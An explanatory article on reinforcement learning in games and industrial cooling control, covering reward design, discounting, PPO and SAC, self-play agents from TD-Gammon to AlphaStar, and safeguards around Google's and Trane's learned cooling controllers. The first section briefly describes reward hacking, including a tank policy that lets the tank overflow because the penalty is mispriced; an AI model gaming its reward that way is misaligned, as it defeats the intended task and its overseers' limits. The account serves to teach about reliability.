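# Reinforcement learning in video games, simulators and industrial processes, and the limits of its reliability

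## How reinforcement learning works, and what reliability means in a game, a simulator and a plant

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer supplies the score and a place to practise, which can be a game, a simulator or a real machine, but doesn't have to supply examples of correct decisions. Researchers have trained game-playing programs by trial and error since the 1950s, and since 2016 engineers have also used the method on cooling systems and parts of chemical and gas plants.

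### A tank with two limits

A water tank at a factory can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Water arrives from upstream at a varying rate, and a pump sends it on. The level has to stay between 20% and 80% of the tank's height, because the pump may run dry below that range and the tank may overflow above it. A program sets the pump's speed every 3 minutes.

In RL terms, the program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The state is the information that bears on what happens next: the level, the inflow, the hour and the price of electricity. The action is the pump speed. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For the tank, it could be minus the electricity bill for those 3 minutes, with a further penalty whenever the level is outside the limits. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what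 it does. In deep RL, this rule is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, and training changes the policy to increase it.

Choosing the state takes some care because most RL theory assumes that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one (the Markov assumption). The tank's level alone is not enough, since the right pump speed at 60% depends on whether the level is rising or falling. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that controllers in process plants often lack complete state information, because a sensor is noisy or a quantity has no sensor. One remedy is to add recent measurements to what the agent observes.

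The reward needs at least as much care. Suppose the deduction is 5 points for each step outside the limits, and stopping the pump for one expensive hour saves 120 points. An hour has 20 steps, so a policy that lets the tank stand above 80% for that hour loses 100 points and gains 120. Training will favour it. The arithmetic is correct and the designer got the price of an overflow wrong. (Engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimise in place of rewards to maximise, as Bloor and colleagues do; only the signs change.)

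### How far ahead the agent looks

A tank has no final whistle, so a plain sum of its rewards can grow without bound. RL usually gets round this by counting later rewards for less, with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards and rₜ is the reward at that step. For a task with a fixed end, such as a match or a single batch of a chemical, designers often set γ to 1.

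By a common rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain this with a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends, so it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. The tank's agent acts every 3 minutes, so its horizon is about 5 hours. That is probably long enough for keeping the level between its limits, but it is too short for the electricity price, which follows a daily cycle. A day has 480 steps, and a horizon of that length needs γ = 1 − 1/480, or about 0.998. A saving 12 hours away counts for 9% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 62% at γ = 0.998. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 therefore gains little by emptying the tank on cheap night-time power to make room for the next afternoon.

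Rewards beyond the horizon still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total discount weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold only 63% of the weight, and reaching 95% takes 299 steps, or about 15 hours for the tank.

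Changing γ can also change which action is best. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50, in that order. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a moderate γ takes this branch, but an agent with a very high γ does not, because the later loss almost cancels the gain.

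The meaning of γ also depends on how often the agent acts. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine at several action intervals. They set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between actions and T is the length of time over which rewards should count. If the tank's agent acted every 15 minutes, a one-day window would need a γ of about 0.99, the same value that covered 5 hours at 3-minute steps.

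A very high γ makes learning harder, as Holme and colleagues also describe, because a longer horizon means more actions could have contributed to each outcome. Acting less often shortens the sequence of actions but slows reactions to a sudden change in inflow.

### Learning a policy: value functions, PPO and SAC

The agent cannot observe its return until later rewards have arrived, so most algorithms learn to predict it. A value function estimates the return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy. An action-value function, usually written Q, estimates the return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. Many algorithms learn these estimates by comparing each one with the next reward plus the discounted estimate that follows. For example, the estimate for the tank's present state might be −40, the next reward −1 and the estimate for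 the next state −45. With γ = 0.99, the revised estimate is −1 + 0.99 × (−45) = −45.55, which is 5.55 worse than expected. The algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one and makes the action that led there less likely. Actor-critic methods use two networks, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that represents the value function.

On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy has just taken, and discard the data after each round. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes of optimisation over it. These passes can move the policy far from the one that collected the data, so PPO divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability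 under the old one, and removes any incentive to push this ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the old policy chose full pump speed 30% of the time in some state, one round of training gains nothing by raising that above 36%. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. It averaged 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it.

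Off-policy algorithms can also learn from the actions of older policies or of a different controller. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes one such algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent keeps trying alternatives while dropping clearly poor ones. Haarnoja and colleagues criticize PPO and similar methods for needing fresh samples for nearly every update. Reusing data is attractive for a plant, where new data is expensive and old operating logs may be plentiful. However, it also makes training with neural networks less stable, and SAC is designed to reduce this instability.

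Most training happens in a simulator because learning takes so many steps. Even relatively simple tasks can take millions, according to Haarnoja and colleagues, and one million 3-minute steps on the tank would take 5.7 years. Many of the early actions would be close to random, and the tank would overflow. A simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and a simulated overflow does no damage. Gazi and colleagues find that deep RL has tended to succeed where the agent could practise at length in the target environment or an accurate simulator, and where little changed afterwards. A game agent can practise in the game it will play, but a plant's simulator is a model with errors in it. The loss of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to real equipment is called the sim-to-real gap. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training,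 is one attempt to narrow it.

### The control system a learned policy joins

Plants had automatic control long before RL, and a learned policy usually has to fit into the existing control system. The standard device is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It calculates the error, which is the difference between a reading and its target, and corrects according to the error's size, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

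Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead, applies the first step, then plans again from the new measurements. It can account explicitly for limits. Bloor and colleagues say its weaknesses are the computation it needs for strongly nonlinear processes and on/off choices, and its handling of uncertainty.

A setpoint is the target that a lower-level controller has to hold, such as a level of 50% or a temperature of 70 °C. Bloor and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which PID controllers form the bottom layer and the layer above adjusts their setpoints to meet economic aims. An RL agent could work in either layer, driving the tank's pump directly or choosing the level for a PID controller to hold. If the process settles much faster than prices change, choosing each setpoint is a separate optimisation problem, and the upper layer can use simpler methods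 than RL. The case for RL is stronger when the process and prices change at similar speeds, as with a tank that takes hours to fill and a price that varies over the day.

Operators monitor and run the plant, and receive its alarms, through a computer system called the distributed control system (DCS). A learned controller typically reads measurements from the DCS and sends its outputs back through it. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, NIST, the US standards institute, classifies such systems as "operational technology", meaning equipment that acts on the physical world and has its own performance, reliability and safety requirements.

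An interlock is an independent automatic action that stops or isolates equipment when a reading crosses a limit. On the tank, a switch might shut the inlet valve when the level reaches 90%, whatever the pump's controller is doing.

### What counts as reliable

A reliable agent does the intended task within limits, repeatedly, under the conditions of use. An agent can have a high average return and still fail any part of this definition. It may have earned its score in an unintended way, sometimes gone dangerously outside the limits, come from the best of ten training runs, or worked only in the simulator.

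How much unreliability is tolerable depends on the setting. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so if one action in 10,000 is harmful, it will take three or four harmful actions a year. Hardly anyone would mind if a computer opponent in a game blundered at that rate. A player would win a match too easily, and the developer might release a patch. In a simulator, the blunder does no harm and engineers can learn from it. In a plant, the same action may spoil a batch, damage a compressor, or trip an interlock and halt production.

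Short trials are a poor guide to such rates. Thirty days of operation contain 2,880 decisions, and if harmful actions occurred independently at a rate of one in 10,000, the controller would have about a 75% chance of completing the month without one. The trial is probably even less informative than this calculation implies, because harmful actions are likely to cluster in unusual conditions (a start-up, a failed sensor, a heatwave) that the month may not include.

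Averages cause a related problem inside the algorithms. A common mathematical framework for RL with constraints requires the policy to satisfy them "in expectation", meaning on average over many runs. Bloor and colleagues consider this typically insufficient for most engineering systems. A cap on average overflow, for example, permits a rare, large flood as long as the other days are dry. A stricter version requires the level to stay within its limits with at least a set probability at every step. The tank has 480 steps a day, so even a probability of 99.9% would allow a breach about every two days. Partly for this reason, engineers put safety filters and fallback controllers around a learned policy.

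A single mistake does less harm in a game than in a water tank, but a game has human players who look for the agent's weaknesses. Once they find one, they can use it in every match.

The failures of learned agents fall into five kinds, which can overlap:

- A wrong reward: the agent earns a high return without doing the intended task, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.
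- Distribution shift: the situations in use differ from the situations in training.
- An opponent who searches for weaknesses: a person, or a second agent trained for the purpose (an adversarial policy), steers a strong agent into positions that it handles badly.
- Variation between training runs: the same algorithm with the same settings produces a good policy from one random starting point and a poor one from another.
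- Breach of a limit: an action takes equipment, product or people outside the permitted range, whatever it does for the return.

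## Game agents trained by playing against themselves, 1992 to 2019

Researchers tried reinforcement learning on games long before engineers tried it on cooling systems, because games lack most of the water tank's difficulties. The rules determine who won, so the score is exact. A computer can easily play thousands of games, and a lost game harms nobody. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, adds that board games demand expert skill even though their inputs and measures of success are clear-cut. A two-player game needs an opponent, so in self-play the agent trains against current or past copies of itself.

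### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, was a neural network that estimated the outcome of a backgammon game from a given position. After each dice roll, the program evaluated the position each legal move led to and played the move with the best expected result. During training, it chose the moves for both sides.

The network learned by temporal-difference (TD) learning, the general name for correcting each estimate towards the next, as in the tank example. After each move, the program changed the network's weights w by

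Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × [∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …]

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Yₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. Suppose the estimated chance of a White win falls from 0.60 to 0.52 in one move. The rule lowers the 0.60 estimate, and with λ = 0.7 it also corrects the estimate one move earlier at 70% strength and the one before that at 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

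Training began with random weights, so some early games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. The stronger versions were also given Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, so they did not learn backgammon entirely from scratch.

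TD-Gammon 1.0, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, which had more training and searched a short way ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games at a 1992 tournament. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but Robertie also studied the program's play and judged it very close to that of the best humans. He found small errors in the endgame and in its use of the doubling cube, which raises the stakes. The training had not covered the cube, and Tesauro had added a formula for it afterwards.

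The dice probably also helped the learning, because they lead to varied positions even when the same network plays both sides. A program for chess or Go has to get that variety another way.

### Atari games from pixels

The next landmark was the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues trained on single-player Atari games, with no opponent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes DQN and takes TD-Gammon as its starting point. DQN received the screen's pixels and estimated an action value, Q, for each joystick action. It learned by Q-learning, a form of TD learning in which each correction assumes that the agent will take the best next action.

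Consecutive frames of a game look nearly the same, and a network that learns from them in order tends to fit the latest scene and get worse at older ones. DQN therefore stored its past steps and learned from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. The same design and training set-up produced agents with superhuman scores in three games, according to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021).

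Games with rare rewards remained difficult. Agents of this kind explore by occasionally taking a random action, which works only if random actions sometimes earn a reward. If the first reward required 20 correct actions in a row, with four choices each time, purely random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) trained agents on two such games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, starting from points that human players had reached. Their agents scored substantially better than earlier methods. By 2020 another group had reported success in 57 Atari games (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

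### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, too many for a program to examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others, and a value network estimated who would win from a position, so the program didn't have to play each line to the end. A tree search used both networks and looked further ahead along the moves that continued to score well.

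AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human games. AlphaZero used no human games and learned from its own searches instead. A search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training moved the policy network towards the search's choices and the value network towards the final results of the games. The improved networks then improved the next searches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports wins over Stockfish, a leading chess program, although AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

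AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called Lee the best player of the last decade in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) describes how AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4, its only loss, until Lee played a move 78 that commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis wrote that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and 9to5Google quotes him as saying that the program registered the mistake only around move 87. For about eight moves, then, the program chose its moves using a badly wrong estimate of the position.

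According to DW, Lee told reporters that AlphaGo had more difficulty playing black and responded badly to an unexpected move. His one win is weak evidence for either claim, and five games gave him little chance to look for other weaknesses.

### Two gaps in plain self-play

A self-play agent practices only against opponents that its own training produces. Suppose an early version tries an unusual opening, plays it clumsily and loses. Training makes the opening less likely, so later versions get little practice against it. A human who has mastered the opening can then take the agent into positions it has hardly seen.

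OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017 with a bot for one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game. The bot beat several professionals, but a player called Pajkatt won a game by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but had never played against an opponent who bought the wand early. OpenAI added the purchase to the options used in training. Visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three more ways to win. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell.

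The other gap comes from strategies that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose the first version of an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against a copy of itself, paper earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per game. Rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25, so training shifts the agent towards paper. Suppose the second version plays only paper. Scissors is now the best reply, and after that rock:

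| Version | Plays | Against the version before | Against version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paper | Wins 0.25 per game | Draws |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins every game | Wins every game |
| 4 | Rock | Wins every game | Loses every game |

A graph of each version's results against its predecessor would show steady success, yet version 4 loses every game to version 2.

Training against all past versions, known as fictitious self-play, breaks this cycle. Once the past opponents contain rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, every choice earns 0 on average, so the agent has no reason to keep switching. In larger games, however, the method can give an agent little reward for fixing a rare loss. If the agent beats 99 past opponents every time and always loses to the hundredth, fixing that loss can raise its average win rate only from 99% to 100%. The method also doesn't prepare the agent for strategies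 that no past version has used.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI went on to the full game of Dota 2, in which two teams of five players each defend a base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. Five copies of one network controlled the team's five characters, called heroes. The system trained with ordinary PPO, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It earned reward for gathering resources and staying alive as well as for winning.

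Much of the novelty was in the scale. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the agent played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. A game took about 20,000 steps, so the discount factor had to be very high. With a step every 0.133 seconds, γ = 0.9993 gives a horizon of about 3 minutes. Berner and colleagues found that a trained agent improved further when they lengthened the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes.

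In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules governed item purchases and the courier that delivered the items. At every step, the agent also received as data all the information that a human would have to click around the map to see. OpenAI had tried pools of up to 25 heroes, but the agent was not learning them fast enough to reach professional level in time.

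Updates to the game created more work for the developers. They moved to version 7.21d eight days before the match, which was possible only because they had written tools to transfer a trained network into a changed game and continue training it. They made more than twenty such transfers in ten months. If developers have to retrain an agent to keep its strength through an update, its results do not show that it can cope with the change unaided.

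The choice of heroes could also decide a game. In August 2018, an audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for OpenAI Five, which then lost to a team it had just beaten twice. OpenAI (2018) reports that before play began, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%. Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals with line-ups from a third party, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

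After the win over OG, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days to see whether anyone could beat it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes before play began. Excluding those games, the agent's win rate was 99.0%.

The 42 losses are more informative about robustness. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that 29 teams won at least once and one team won ten games. If humans had the same independent 0.6% chance of winning every game, they would win both games in a pair only about once in 30,000 pairs. Part of the difference is that some teams were much better than average. But ONE Esports attributes the ten wins to consistent split-pushing, which means attacking in separate places and avoiding large fights. OpenAI Five relied heavily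 on large fights, so the team had probably found a real weakness. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, since split-pushing takes skill.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army with only a partial view of the opponent. Cycles among strategies are common because each type of army has others that beat it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. It does worse when it first builds aircraft because it uses them badly, so training discourages aircraft before the agent can learn to use them.

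The remedy for this second problem was human data. AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalised it for moving too far from human play. For the cycles, DeepMind trained a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents have to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past members of the league, and reserve 15% for past main agents they can no longer beat and past exploiters.
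- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league keeps a frozen copy as a future opponent. The exploiter then goes back to the imitation-trained network and starts again.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

An exploiter does not have to be good in general. In rock-paper-scissors, it would play scissors whenever the main agent began to favour paper, and the loss would train the main agent to play paper less often.

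The league also changes how often an agent meets each past opponent. The chance of playing an opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the league favours harder opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so 76% of games are against the hardest opponent. The agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth would now play all of these games against the hundredth.

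In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against past opponents. However, the lowest win rate of the plain self-play agents against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept past opponents. This forgetting would not have been visible from the rating alone. Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

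### AlphaStar against professionals

An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Dario Wünsch (TLO) played a race, or faction, that was not his speciality, while Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) played the race he specialised in. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the matches used one race and one map, and the agent had direct access to the game's data, so it did not need to move the camera to see different parts of the map. The professionals also faced a different agent in every game, so neither could learn one agent's habits and exploit them in the next game.

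In January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new prototype that did have to move the camera, and won. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that MaNa exploited an obvious failure in how the agent managed its units. He lists three possible causes of the loss: the camera, a shorter training time (7 days), and flaws that the earlier agents shared but that MaNa had not yet discovered. He suspects the first two, but DeepMind changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated from one game. The prototype was rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above either professional, but that rating came from games against other agents.

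The argument over speed concerned AlphaStar's earlier wins. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against MaNa's 390, and concluded that it had won by making better decisions. Korzekwa found that MaNa acted fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving orders, while AlphaStar acted fastest in battle. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar sustained nearly 500 precise actions a minute or more for at least 5 seconds of fighting. In games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a human exceeding about 450 in combat, and one winner never passed 215. He concluded that speed had probably decided the matches, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics assumed. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

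For the final version, DeepMind required the agent to use the camera and capped it at 22 actions per 5 seconds, limits that TLO helped to set. This version played all three races on the public European server and reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. Speed is a less likely explanation for this result because doubling or removing the cap in a smaller experiment did not make the agent stronger. The agent played 30 games per race in the final test. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four that remained from training.

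AlphaStar played these games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. OpenAI's public matches came closer to measuring this, because players knew what they were facing, could try again and shared what they found. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of the final system's weaknesses.

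## Cooling data centres and buildings, 2016 to 2022

In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind announced that neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. Cooling has no equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play, so the networks had to learn from a working plant.

### From advice to direct control at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that advised human operators. It learned from existing records of temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could drop recommendations likely to break an operating limit.

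Evans and Gao describe the 40% saving in cooling energy as consistent in one paragraph and as "up to 40 percent" in another. Their evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing, when PUE fell after the recommendations were turned on and rose after they were turned off. That makes a real effect likely, but one day is not enough to estimate the saving over a year. The saving was also a much smaller share of total energy use. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15% cut in overhead, which is all the energy not used by the computers. If a data centre used 12 kWh of overhead for every 100 kWh of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 kWh, or 1.6% of the total.

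The operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether the system could carry them out itself. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of actions, and sent the best permitted combination to the plant.

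Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software rejected actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits. The software monitored the plant for breaches and stayed in constant contact with it. After a breach, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The plant's conventional rules remained available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any safeguard was triggered.

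Gamble and Gao put the improvement at 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, measured as energy used per unit of cooling. The comparison was with the plants' own performance before AI control, so any change in weather, computing load or equipment also affected the result. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The season may also explain part of the rise, because the graph runs from September to July and one operator praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water. The 30% can't be compared with the 40% from 2016, because both the measure and the baseline had changed.

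In 2016, Evans and Gao promised to publish an explanation of their method. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

There is some doubt about what kind of controller Google built, because there is no technical paper on it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed RL, because no public primary source establishes that it used RL rather than predictive control. A predictive controller plans with a model of the plant, while an RL controller can instead learn an action value, which here would be an estimate of future energy use. Google's two posts describe networks that score possible actions, which fits both kinds of controller.

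An earlier survey, Li's *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), lists data-centre cooling at Google among the uses of RL, but it describes a separate system that controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. Its designers, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, call it both RL and MPC in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), because it learned a model of the floor by trying actions and then planned with that model. They also class Google's earlier work on PUE as MPC.

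The best evidence that Google's 2018 data-centre system used RL comes from DeepMind and Google's later work on commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its core RL algorithm as "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. RL therefore seems the likelier description of the 2018 system, although a comparison in a paper about other buildings is fairly weak evidence. The label has little bearing on how much energy Google saved, but it affects whether the system can be counted as proof that RL works in industry.

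### How the Trane controller chose its settings

Luo and colleagues ran their experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Both sites used a chiller plant. Chillers cool water by refrigeration, and pumps send it to the buildings, where it absorbs heat from the air. A second loop of water carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers outside. Hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, normally determine which machines run and what setpoints they follow. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over most of these decisions. It sent setpoints to the existing equipment controllers, like the upper layer of the control hierarchy described earlier.

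BCOOLER acted every five minutes. Its reward was the plant's energy use with a minus sign, and each decision took several steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them met the 59 limits that Trane and the building managers had placed on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of each reading that had to stay within a limit, such as the temperature of the water supply. There were 24 of these limits.
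3. BCOOLER discarded any combination that the networks predicted would break a limit, with a margin for their uncertainty.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted power, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it explored by making a random choice that favoured promising but uncertain combinations.

The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights, so their disagreement served as a rough measure of uncertainty. For example, the supply water might have a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the networks might predict an average of 44.7 °F for some combination. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.2 °F, the cautious estimate is 44.9 °F and BCOOLER keeps the combination. If it is 0.5 °F, the estimate is 45.2 °F and BCOOLER discards the combination.

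BCOOLER then takes uncertainty into account when choosing among the remaining combinations. Suppose combination A has a predicted power of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW, and B has 505 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW. BCOOLER normally adds the standard deviation to the prediction, giving 520 for A and 510 for B, so it chooses B. When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation, giving 480 for A and 500 for B, so A is the more likely choice. Trying A gives the networks data where their predictions disagree. The filter still applies during exploration, but filters of this kind protect the plant only as far as their predictions are right.

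The engineers retrained the networks each day on data up to the day before. The training used the power measured over the following 15 minutes, so it did not need the chained estimates of TD learning. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed window to a discount factor partly because building managers found the window easier to understand.

The sequence of operations remained the default, and BCOOLER took control only after an operator turned a switch. The sequence of operations took over again if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable combination. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. Both DeepMind's team and Trane could turn BCOOLER off, after which Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

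### Learning from a plant's own logs

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, only a little under a year of logs from the sequence of operations. Because that controller followed fixed rules, it made nearly the same choices whenever conditions were the same, so its logs contained little evidence of what other choices would have done. In the water tank example from the first section, if the old controller always ran the pump at full speed above 60%, its logs would have no record of half speed at those levels.

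The networks trained on these logs often predicted power from the other measurements alone, without using the settings. Their predictions still matched the logs well because the settings had hardly varied, but such networks are useless for choosing settings.

The team therefore wrote tests based on what cooling engineers knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW), but less when it needs 800 tons. A test changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted power rose or fell as expected, and by about the right amount. Tests of a few dozen such relationships became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

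Giving each group of predictions its own small set of relevant inputs improved the results. So did discarding the old controller's data and training only on BCOOLER's, although there was about ten times more of the old data. Some of these changes increased ordinary prediction errors, which the team accepted in exchange for models that represented cause and effect better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it actually saves.

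Lazic and colleagues tested the value of exploration more directly on Google's server floor. They trained one model on three hours of deliberate, random changes to fans and valves, within a safe range and with a cap on each change. They trained another on a week of logs from the floor's PID controllers, 56 times as much data. When temperature and pressure were close to target, the controller that used the exploration data had a 7% lower average cost. It was also cheaper in all four combinations of water temperature and server load they compared. They tested each model for only about a day, so the 7% is a rough figure.

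Exploration took little time on the server floor because the air responded quickly to control changes and the model was simple. The Trane plants yielded only about 300 examples a day, and their managers expected BCOOLER to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks.

### Comparing two controllers in changing weather

Two controllers cannot run the same plant at once, so a live test has to compare them at different times. Suppose a plant uses 100 kWh in a cool hour and 200 kWh in a hot one, whichever controller is running. If 60% of the new controller's hours happen to be cool, but only 40% of the old one's, they average 140 and 160 kWh per hour. The new controller then appears to save 12.5%, but the difference is entirely due to the weather.

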